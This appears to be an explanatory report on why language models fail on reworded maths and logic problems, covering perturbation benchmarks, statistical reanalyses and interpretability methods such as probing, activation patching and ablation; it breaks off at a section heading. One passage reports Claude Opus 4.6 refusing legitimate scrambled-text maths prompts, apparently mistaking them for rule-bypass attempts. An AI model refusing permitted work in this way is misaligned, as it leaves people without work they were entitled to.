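# Fragile reasoning in language models and the mechanistic evidence for pattern-specific shortcuts

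## The two explanations and how they are tested inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Such models solve many mathematical and logical problems, but a model that solves one problem may fail when its names, numbers, order or wording are changed in ways that should not matter. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, call this a robustness failure, meaning inconsistent performance across minor variations of a task. Researchers usually find these failures by editing the prompt and comparing the outputs, but two explanations fit such results about equally well. One is that the model applies shortcuts tied to patterns that were common in its training text. The other is that the model has the rule the problem requires, but represents the edited problem internally in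 a form that the rule cannot use. Distinguishing between them requires examining the model's internal activity, which is the subject of mechanistic interpretability.

Here is a short problem: "Nadia has 14 stamps. She gives 5 to Omar and then buys 8 more. How many stamps does Nadia have?" The answer is 14 − 5 + 8 = 17. Renaming the two people Ingrid and Tunde doesn't change the answer. Changing the numbers to 31, 12 and 6 makes the answer 25, but the steps are the same. Adding the sentence "Two of the stamps she bought are older than the rest" to the original problem leaves the answer at 17, because the age of a stamp doesn't affect the count.

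Each of these edits is a perturbation, a change made to a problem to test whether the model's answer changes only when it should. The new names and the extra sentence are meaning-preserving perturbations because they change neither the correct answer nor the steps to reach it. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic generates many such variants. A model that answers 15 to the version with the older stamps has presumably subtracted the 2. Some changes also move a problem out of distribution, meaning it differs from the training examples in a specified way. For example, a sum of nine-digit numbers is out of distribution for a model trained only on sums of numbers with up to three digits.

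A shortcut is a procedure that gives right answers on familiar patterns without carrying out the computation the task requires. "Subtract the number after *gives*, add the number after *buys*" would solve the stamp problem and hundreds like it, but it would fail if Omar gave 5 stamps to Nadia, because the 5 should then be added to her total. An abstract rule works on roles or variables, so it applies whatever fills them. In the stamp problem, the abstract rule is to add what the owner receives and subtract what the owner parts with, whoever the owner is.

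*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test that asks which of two statements is consistent with an argument. One research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the correct choice. When researchers altered the dataset to remove that cue, BERT's performance dropped to roughly random guessing. This case is unusually clear because BERT lost all of its apparent ability. When a model loses only ten points after names are changed, the cause is much harder to diagnose, since a partial loss fits either explanation.

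The competing explanation is that the fault lies in the representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes an item, quantity or relation. In the stamp problem, this could go wrong in at least three ways. The number 14 might be present but in a form that later layers cannot use. The amounts might all be usable but linked to the wrong owners, so that the 8 is assigned to Omar; researchers call the internal link between an item and its value or role "binding". Or the part of the model that adds and subtracts might work correctly but receive poor input, such as a weakly encoded 5, or the irrelevant 2 alongside the 5. These faults need different repairs, because converting a number into a usable form does not help if the number is linked to the wrong person.

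### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out, the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. With some normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

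$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, Attn the layer's attention heads and MLP its feed-forward part. Because each step is an addition, the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that any component has written since. That is what lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed.

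An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position, it computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It converts the matches into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream. Because the head has no access to later positions, the activity at "14" contains no information about the question that follows. Putting the question first changes the information available at each position, even though the problem means the same.

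The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Each MLP neuron corresponds to one row of $W_1$, which determines the inputs that make it fire, and one column of $W_2$, the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream when it fires. $\sigma$ makes the response non-linear, for instance by turning negative values into zero. A neuron that fires on a narrow set of inputs is a plausible place to find a shortcut, and the heuristic neurons that researchers have described in arithmetic are of this kind. However, Barez and colleagues stress that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so this interpretation calls for some caution.

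After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and uses these scores to choose the next token. If the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer, those steps are its chain of thought. Reasoning within the layers, without written steps, is called implicit reasoning. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) study the two separately, partly because the number of layers limits how many steps a model can complete implicitly, while writing steps out lets it continue past that limit.

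A circuit is the subset of a model's components that carries out a given task. Researchers commonly define the task by a set of prompts and count a circuit as found when it reproduces the model's performance on those prompts. A further experiment is therefore needed to show whether a circuit found for "Nadia gives 5 to Omar" also handles the names Ingrid and Tunde. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token and have trouble with behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. The evidence is therefore richest for implicit reasoning and short answers. Because the methods need access to internal activity, outside researchers apply them to open models such as GPT-2 small or Llama-3.1-8B, which are far weaker than the best systems.

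### Reading internal activity

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity. For example, they might train a probe on the activity at "Nadia" to predict how many stamps she holds. Probes take little compute to train, and they can show that a model encoded the right value on a problem it got wrong.

Probes can also mislead. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the main difficulty, which is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it. A flexible probe may even memorise its training examples. One check is to train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If a probe scores 88 per cent on the real labels and 80 on the shuffled ones, we learn little about the model.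 Linear probes tend to do better on this check than complicated ones, which is the main reason for preferring them.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the information a probe can read from a model differs from the information the model uses. The study took a probe for true and false statements in the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, decomposed the model's activity into 16,384 features, and removed small sets of features to see how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own output flipped 13 per cent of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1 per cent. On statements not used to rank the features, the gap between the first two sets narrowed to 12 per cent against 8.5, so the probe-only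 features also affected the model's answers. The ordering held across five repeats, but the study tested only one model on one task.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what affects the answer, in an image model that counts objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the image that held the objects, but those parts had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, they did influence the answer, but the probe could barely read the count. A probe's failure is therefore also poor evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise notes that the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover. This complicates the study of fragile reasoning, because one of the explanations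 proposes that a representation is in the wrong form for the model to use, and the model may be able to use a form that the probe cannot read.

The logit lens reads a middle layer's activity as if it were the model's final output. When Lincroft and colleagues applied it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the activity at "Tower" in layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) argues that a success with the lens tells us more than a success with a probe, because the answer lies along a direction that the model itself later decodes from. That is a fair point, but a success still doesn't show that the decoded token helped produce the answer.

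The logit lens's main weakness is its assumption that middle layers already use the format of the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens, described in the same paper, adds a learned correction for each layer. But the correction is trained to match the model's final output, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can hide the intermediate steps one wants to see in a multi-step problem. The lens is most useful when a correct answer appears partway through the model and then fades. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it to find the layer at which a model counting letters suppresses the correct count.

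### Changing internal activity

Activation patching tests which internal activity causes a model's answer by replacing activity in one run with activity from another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activity, then runs it on the second, where it predicts "Rome". The researcher then runs the second prompt again, replacing the activity at one layer and position with the saved version. If the prediction shifts to "Paris", the swapped-in activity was enough to cause the change.

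Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that moving activity from a successful run into a failing one tests what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while moving it from a failing run into a successful one tests what is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component works only if two earlier ones, A and B, both work. Restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still broken, so a researcher who only restores components one at a time will miss both. Breaking either one, however, has an effect. If A and B are instead backups for each other, restoring either one is enough, but breaking only one has no effect.

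The most serious problem for this question is that patched activity may carry the answer itself. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, activity copied from a late layer of a successful run already reflects everything the earlier layers computed. If patching it into the failing run produces "17", this may show only that the answer was copied. A better experiment uses activity from a problem with a different answer, such as one in which Nadia has 20 stamps, gives away 9 and buys 2, leaving 13. The activity at the number 20 replaces the activity at the number 14 in the original problem. If the model now answers 23, which is 20 − 5 + 8, then its later layers computed with the new value, since copying 13 or 17 could not have produced 23.

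Patching can also put a model into a state that it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two units all lie within a circle of radius $r$. Patching the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ into the state $(r, 0)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the circle. They found measurable departures of this kind with three common intervention methods. Many are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but in constructed examples an unnatural state activated a normally dormant pathway and produced exactly the output that the experimenter's hypothesis predicted.

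An effect measured in one setting may not hold in another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of a component includes its interactions with other components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves that, in idealised cases, patching one site at a time can miss such interactions. But when Kadu and colleagues tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small directly, the interaction was small: altering an earlier head changed the effect of a later one by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of corrupted prompt can also change the result. Finally, a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompt that the researcher used, which matters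 especially here because this report is about how models handle prompts of slightly different kinds.

Ablation means switching off a component, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what depends on it. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by about 41 per cent. Zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6. Setting the selected heads to their average in place of zero gave a drop of about 36, so the choice of method made little difference in that case. Barez and colleagues express such results as a necessity score,

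$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component ablated}}{\text{normal performance}},$$

and recommend a check on specificity as well: how much of the damage falls on the behaviour in question and how much on everything else. Without that check, a head that merely helps the model to process English would look like part of the arithmetic.

The main weakness of ablation is that the rest of the model often compensates for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because changes in other components restore the remaining 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components were already counteracting the ablated one, and that removing it ends this opposition rather than triggering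 a new response. They found this behavior in 52 of the 81 internal directions they tested across four models. Under either explanation, an ablation that does no harm is only weak evidence that the component contributed nothing.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Pattern-specific shortcuts | Sound rule, unusable representation |
|---|---|---|
| Do equivalent problems use the same circuit? | No: different components handle different surface patterns | Yes at the core; the differences lie in what feeds it |
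| What does ablation harm? | Only problems that match one pattern | All problems that need the rule, however worded |
| Is the right information present when the answer is wrong? | Possibly, but no general rule makes use of it | Usually somewhere, but in the wrong form, on the wrong item or too weak |
| Does repairing the representation restore the answer? | No | Yes, and the output follows new values too |

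The test in the bottom row best distinguishes the two explanations. A perfect encoding of the amounts is all a model needs if it has a sound rule for tracking who owns what, but it should not help a model that has no such rule. This holds only if the patch does not also carry the answer, which is why the swap with 20 stamps is worth doing. Finding the right information inside a model that answers wrongly is much weaker evidence. It counts against the idea that the model failed to take in the problem, but a model that relies on shortcuts may also encode every number correctly and then combine them using the wrong rule.

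Telling one rule from two shortcuts depends on where the circuits differ and whether a component needed for one wording is also needed for another. Counting shared attention heads can mislead. Two shortcuts may well share the heads that carry numbers to the end of the prompt and differ only in a few MLP neurons, which would make them look like one rule. Circuits can also differ when there is only one rule, because "Nadia" and "Tunde" may reach it by different routes.

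Both explanations can also be true of the same wrong answer. Components add their contributions to the residual stream, so a rule and a shortcut can affect the final logits at the same time. Suppose that on the original stamp problem a general rule adds 3 to the logit for "17" and a shortcut adds 2 to the same token. Adding the sentence about older stamps degrades the rule's input, so the rule adds only 1 to "17". It also causes the shortcut to subtract, so the shortcut's 2 goes to "15", and the model answers 15. Ablating the shortcut would change the answer to 17, but so would repairing the rule's input, since "17" would then lead by 3 to 2. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would report a clear result for one explanation. A procedure can also be partly abstract and partly a shortcut, such as one that ignores names entirely but works only for two-digit numbers.

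Mitchell and Krakauer note that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition. They cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers who split 51 to 49 on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They also ask whether it would still be right to call correlations "shortcuts" if a large enough system of them gave abilities equivalent to human understanding. Probes, patches and ablations cannot settle these questions. They can show whether a model uses the same mechanism for Nadia and Ingrid, how far that mechanism extends to new numbers and wordings, and what goes wrong inside the model where it stops working. If experimental results are described by saying that a model with the abstract rule "understands" the problem and a model with the shortcut does not, the word can refer only to these findings.

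## Grade-school problems with new numbers and irrelevant sentences

The stamp problem resembles those in GSM8K, a public set of almost 8,800 word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. By 2024 several small open models answered more than 80 per cent of its test questions correctly, but those questions may have been in their training text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would score as well after small changes to the questions. They turned 100 of the test questions into templates, with variables in place of names and numbers. Each variable has a permitted range, and further conditions keep the problem sensible, for example by requiring a whole-number answer. They filled each template 50 times to produce 50 test sets, each a new version of the same 100 problems.

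### The templates and the 2024 results

The researchers gave these sets to 25 models, four from OpenAI and the rest open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every prompt began with eight worked examples and asked for a chain of thought. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although the sets differed only in names and numbers. Changing only the names left average accuracy close to the original score, while changing the numbers lowered it more.

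GSM-Symbolic also makes some problems longer. One template asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. An extra clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the answer to $24. A second clause takes 25 per cent off any bill above $10, which lowers it further to $18. Because these clauses change the answer and the steps, they test performance on harder problems and are not meaning-preserving perturbations.

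Accuracy fell most when problems included sentences that sound relevant but don't affect the answer, which Mirzadeh and colleagues call "NoOp" statements. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Another problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview subtracted the 10 per cent and answered $261.90 instead of the correct $291.

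| Model (2024), per cent correct | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

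The paper's most quoted figure comes from Phi-3-mini, which lost more than 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match a problem to similar ones in their training data and reproduce the steps that went with them, rather than reasoning formally. The kiwi error fits this explanation well, since a phrase like "five of them were" may often have come before a subtraction in the training text. They also observed that models tend to multiply when a problem contains the word "discount", whatever the context. Their account is a version of the shortcut explanation, and the only evidence for it is which answers were right and wrong.

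### Sampling error and larger numbers

A score on 100 questions is only an estimate of a model's ability. If a model answers each of $N$ questions correctly with probability $p$, its number of right answers has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)},$$

which is about 3.4 for a model that gets 87 out of 100. A 95 per cent confidence interval around Gemma2-9B-it's 87 runs from about 79 to 92, so it just includes the model's average of 79.1 on the new versions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to all 25 models in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on ICLR Blogposts. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

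Two of the four significant differences are doubtful because they depend on what looks like a copying error. The published results give the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B the same score and standard deviation on the new questions, although the two versions were 13 points apart on the originals. The two versions of Gemma-7B also have identical results on the new questions, despite a 17-point gap on the originals. The base version of Llama3-8B is the only model that improved significantly, and the base version of Gemma-7B is one of the three that declined significantly.

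Ivanova and colleagues also tested the models as a group. Because models from the same family are not independent, they kept only one model per family, which left seven models. The decline was just significant when they kept the largest model of each family ($p = 0.047$) but not when they kept the smallest ($p = 0.078$).

They also rejected Mirzadeh and colleagues' argument that the wider spread of scores on longer problems is a sign that pattern matching becomes harder. The formula above gives the widest spread when $p$ is one half, so scores that fall from 80 per cent towards 50 must spread out, whatever the cause of the fall. The fall itself is harder to dismiss. Gemma2-9B-it's score dropped from 79.1 to 68.1 with the first extra clause and to 41.8 with the second. If each clause had multiplied the chance of success by the same factor, the last score would have been about 59. The second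 clause may be harder than the first, since in the phone problem it adds a condition and a percentage.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner should not be modelled as a coin that lands heads 87 per cent of the time. It should either solve every renamed copy of a problem or fail them all, whereas Gemma2-9B got some copies right and others wrong. They accept that the declines are not significant on their critics' assumptions. Their reply is strong where only the names change, because new names cannot make the arithmetic harder. But it supports only a claim about inconsistency, and a model can be inconsistent from one copy to the next without doing worse on average.

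Ivanova and colleagues had only the published averages to work with. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and so had the result for every question. They could then compare each problem with its own variants, using the model

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t,$$

where $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ stands for the difficulty of template $t$. $\beta_1$ is the effect of being a new version once the difficulty of the problem is taken out. It was significant for 8 of the 20 models. At a 5 per cent threshold one would expect about one false alarm in 20 tests, so chance is unlikely to account for all eight.

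The new numbers were also larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in the two sets of questions and found a clear upward shift. They measured each question's calculation load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The stamp problem with 14, 5 and 8 has a load of 2.75, and the version with 31, 12 and 6 has a load of 3.35. When they added this load to the statistical model, the effect of being a new version was no longer significant in four of the eight cases.

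One template shows how the shift came about. In the original question, a child receives 62 toys, including 31 building blocks and 8 stuffed animals. The template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it cannot produce the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition and estimated how much these ranges would lower accuracy. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three sums right was 82.1 per cent with the template's ranges and 86.6 per cent with smaller ones. That 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8B, the gap was under one point.

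Arithmetic errors do not explain every drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the equations from Gemma2-9B-it's answers and found that 98.9 per cent were correct on the original questions and 98.3 per cent on the new ones. At four equations per answer, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but accuracy fell by eight. Długosz and colleagues found little or no effect of number size in Gemma-2-9B or in Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics. They see no explanation for these two models' results except that the models repeat patterns from training.

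Other models seem to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's deficit on the new versions persisted when Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples, but disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation. This suggests that Phi-2 set up the problems correctly and then miscalculated. Gemma-2B, which is about the same size, lost its deficit when the examples listed the given quantities before the solution. That would help if the model had trouble with binding when representing the problem. The researchers offer these diagnoses as hypotheses for internal experiments to test, because changing the prompt format alters several things at once. The shortcut explanation fits Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral best.

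### What an irrelevant sentence tests

None of these objections applies to the NoOp result. Ivanova and colleagues repeated their tests on it and found that all 25 models did significantly worse. Długosz and colleagues did not examine it.

A different objection is that some of the added sentences were not clearly irrelevant. One NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer, $60, ignores the donation, but the word "if" suggests that the donation affects the answer. Both o1-mini and o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39.

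*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests how much this matters. Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic team worked, had not released the NoOp questions, so the replication used 945 new ones that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the same style. On the full set, accuracy fell about as far as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which added sentences were truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. For example, it accepted a sentence about four of the boys in a problem being siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one about a referee later confirming three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

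The replication shows that careless wording can produce a large NoOp effect, but it doesn't show that careless wording produced the original one. Other models probably also ignore the sentences that GPT-5.5 recognises as irrelevant, so the filter may have removed the hard cases along with the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would have kept 36 per cent of the same sentences, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 per cent, and the two agreed only modestly. The losses disappeared under either judge, which makes the finding somewhat stronger. The post's conclusion that the models were making a reasonable inference still seems too generous when the answer is 185 kiwis, because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and that includes the small ones.

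Distracting passages also affect models that reason at length. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that these models became less accurate and wrote more as the passages became more similar to the question. Longer passages did not lead to longer answers, so the models seem to have written more because they treated similar material as useful.

Accuracy scores don't explain why a model subtracts the five small kiwis. The model may have a shortcut that turns "five of them were smaller" into "minus five". It may have a sound rule for adding up what Oliver picked, but apply it to the wrong quantities because it represents the five as fruit he no longer has. Or it may represent everything correctly but interpret the question as asking for a total without the small ones. The chain of thought shows the model computing 88 − 5 = 83 and answering 185, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

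One of Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments weakens the case for simple pattern matching. They replaced the eight worked examples with eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant sentence, so a model that copies familiar steps had the right ones to copy. Most of the stronger models they tested this way hardly improved, while some weaker ones improved a great deal. Ivanova and colleagues remark that the stronger models seem, if anything, to struggle to match the pattern. The shortcut explanation can account for this if a habit from training overrides the examples, but it then fits both success and failure in copying. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that behavioural studies of this kind agree on the effect but do not locate it inside the model.

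### Frontier and open models in 2026

Simple changes to names and numbers now lower the best models' scores only slightly, so researchers have turned to harsher changes. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They altered the text in 14 ways that a short program can undo, without changing the mathematics. One change puts "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the word order, alternate the letters of two different problems, or write the text in a zigzag across several rows. In the prompt, they explain the change and tell the model to restore the text before solving the problem.

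GPT-5.4 lost an average of 7 per cent across the changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did far worse. Qwen3-30B lost 47 per cent and Nemotron-7B lost 55. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7 per cent, mostly because it refused prompts with scrambled letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to bypass its rules.

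They interpret the open models' losses as a sign that the models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. But a model must restore the text before it can attempt the mathematics, so some losses may reflect a failure to restore it. Gemini scored 98 per cent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65 per cent when the same text ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16 per cent on the row layout and close to zero on the column layout. The problems were identical in both layouts, so the difference must come from reading the text. The limit of 32,000 tokens for both steps may also have cut off some longer attempts.

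Golikov and colleagues also asked models to solve several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini kept their accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 and every open model became less accurate. In the models that got worse, earlier working evidently interferes with later working, but this is a separate weakness from any trouble with altered text. Testing whether altered text harms the reasoning itself would require scoring only the attempts in which the model correctly restored the problem.

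Ordinary typing errors still affect frontier models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, mistyped one letter in 10 per cent of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent. With extended reasoning on, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent. Adding filler such as "um" made almost no difference to the models in the study. Some of the loss on mathematics may not be a failure of reasoning, because damaged numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K, and a reader cannot recover the original number if a typo changes 14 to 24.

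Zhu and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models. A misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens, which draw attention away from the rest of the problem. Restoring the original attention pattern while leaving the broken tokens in place made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Restoring both the tokens and the attention pattern recovered 71 per cent of its lost accuracy, and between 45 and 54 per cent in two of the other models. This places the damage in the representation of the input. It reveals little about how the model processes a clean input, because restoring both nearly recreates the original run, so a shortcut that worked on the original problem would work again.

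Puzzles about unfamiliar languages allow a cleaner test because researchers can remove one shortcut, prior knowledge of the language. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives phrases in a language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and apply them. A model that learned Finnish in training can skip that work on a Finnish problem, so Khouja and colleagues disguised each language by swapping its letters, under rules that kept the puzzle solvable. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. A random swap would destroy that regularity, so they replaced such vowels in pairs.

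The best score fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the disguised ones. Losses were especially large for widely spoken languages such as Japanese and Italian, as we would expect if models had been relying on prior knowledge of the language. Losses were about as large on five problems not yet published online, so memorised answers cannot explain all of the drop. Part of the loss comes from how strange the disguise is. In a trial with 172 people on six of the easier problems, scores were 5.7 per cent lower on the disguised versions, and reasoning models lost 5.8 per cent on the same six.

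GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.03 or less when Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the disguised problems, so guessing and prior knowledge contribute very little. A model that scores 0.48 must therefore be inferring rules from the examples and applying them to new words, but it does so unreliably. GPT-5, the top model, scored 0.29 when the researchers counted only its worst result across the disguised and original versions of each question.

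Newer models do considerably better on fresh puzzles of this type. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), members of the official jury of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad graded AI systems' answers to problems the systems had not seen, using the same rubrics as for the 255 contestants from 46 countries. Claude Opus 4.8 earned the equivalent of a gold medal. Two systems that ran on a single modest graphics processor for 30 minutes scored in the range of the bottom 5 per cent of contestants.

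Frontier systems have also produced new results in research mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The conjecture had been open until then, so Claude had no existing proof to recall. For frontier systems, this rules out the broadest reading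 of the 2024 results, that language models can only replay solutions to problems like those in their training data.

The proof described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) does not show that AI systems are reliable on every easy problem. By his account, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. A proof checker also rejects false steps, so a system can reach a correct proof after many failed attempts. A person who types a word problem into a chatbot has no such checker. Stronger models have since replaced the frontier models in the perturbation tests, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the accuracy losses in those tests may no longer be typical.

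The successes of frontier systems do not settle the question for the smaller models that most internal studies examine. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69.8 to 42.0 per cent on GSM8K when Zhu and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters in a tenth of the words. In another of their experiments, at the same rate, it lost only about one point. A model of that size may rely on shortcuts that Claude does not need, or it may apply the same rules to worse representations. Findings from one small model also cannot be assumed to hold for others, because Phi-2, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-9B responded very differently to the same prompt changes.

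## Arithmetic by many small rules

The stamp problem requires a model to calculate 14 − 5 + 8 at some point, whatever its names and wording. Researchers have traced calculations with two numbers through several open models, in places down to single neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics". In their account, many neurons each respond to one simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it, and the right answer ends up with the highest score. This differs from both memorising the answers and following a general procedure, like the column arithmetic that children learn.

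### How Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68

The running example is the prompt "226 − 68 =", and the main model is Llama3-8B, without extra training on arithmetic. This model has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so the prompt has four tokens and the answer, 158, has one. The model must therefore produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers, at the position of the equals sign.

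The first feed-forward layer adds information to each number separately. For example, one neuron fires on numbers above 100, and another fires on numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy the parts of the problem to the equals sign, with one head copying the first number, another the minus sign, and another the second number. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20.

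From layer 16 onwards, MLP neurons at the equals sign turn this information into an answer. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the two numbers, for instance by firing when the first is even. Its output often provides a feature for later neurons to use rather than favouring a particular answer.

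Together, these neurons can pick out 158 even if each one promotes many different results. Suppose that one neuron promotes results between 150 and 180, another promotes even results, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three patterns. If a fourth neuron promotes results between 140 and 165, then 158 is the only number that all four promote.

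### Evidence for the bag of heuristics

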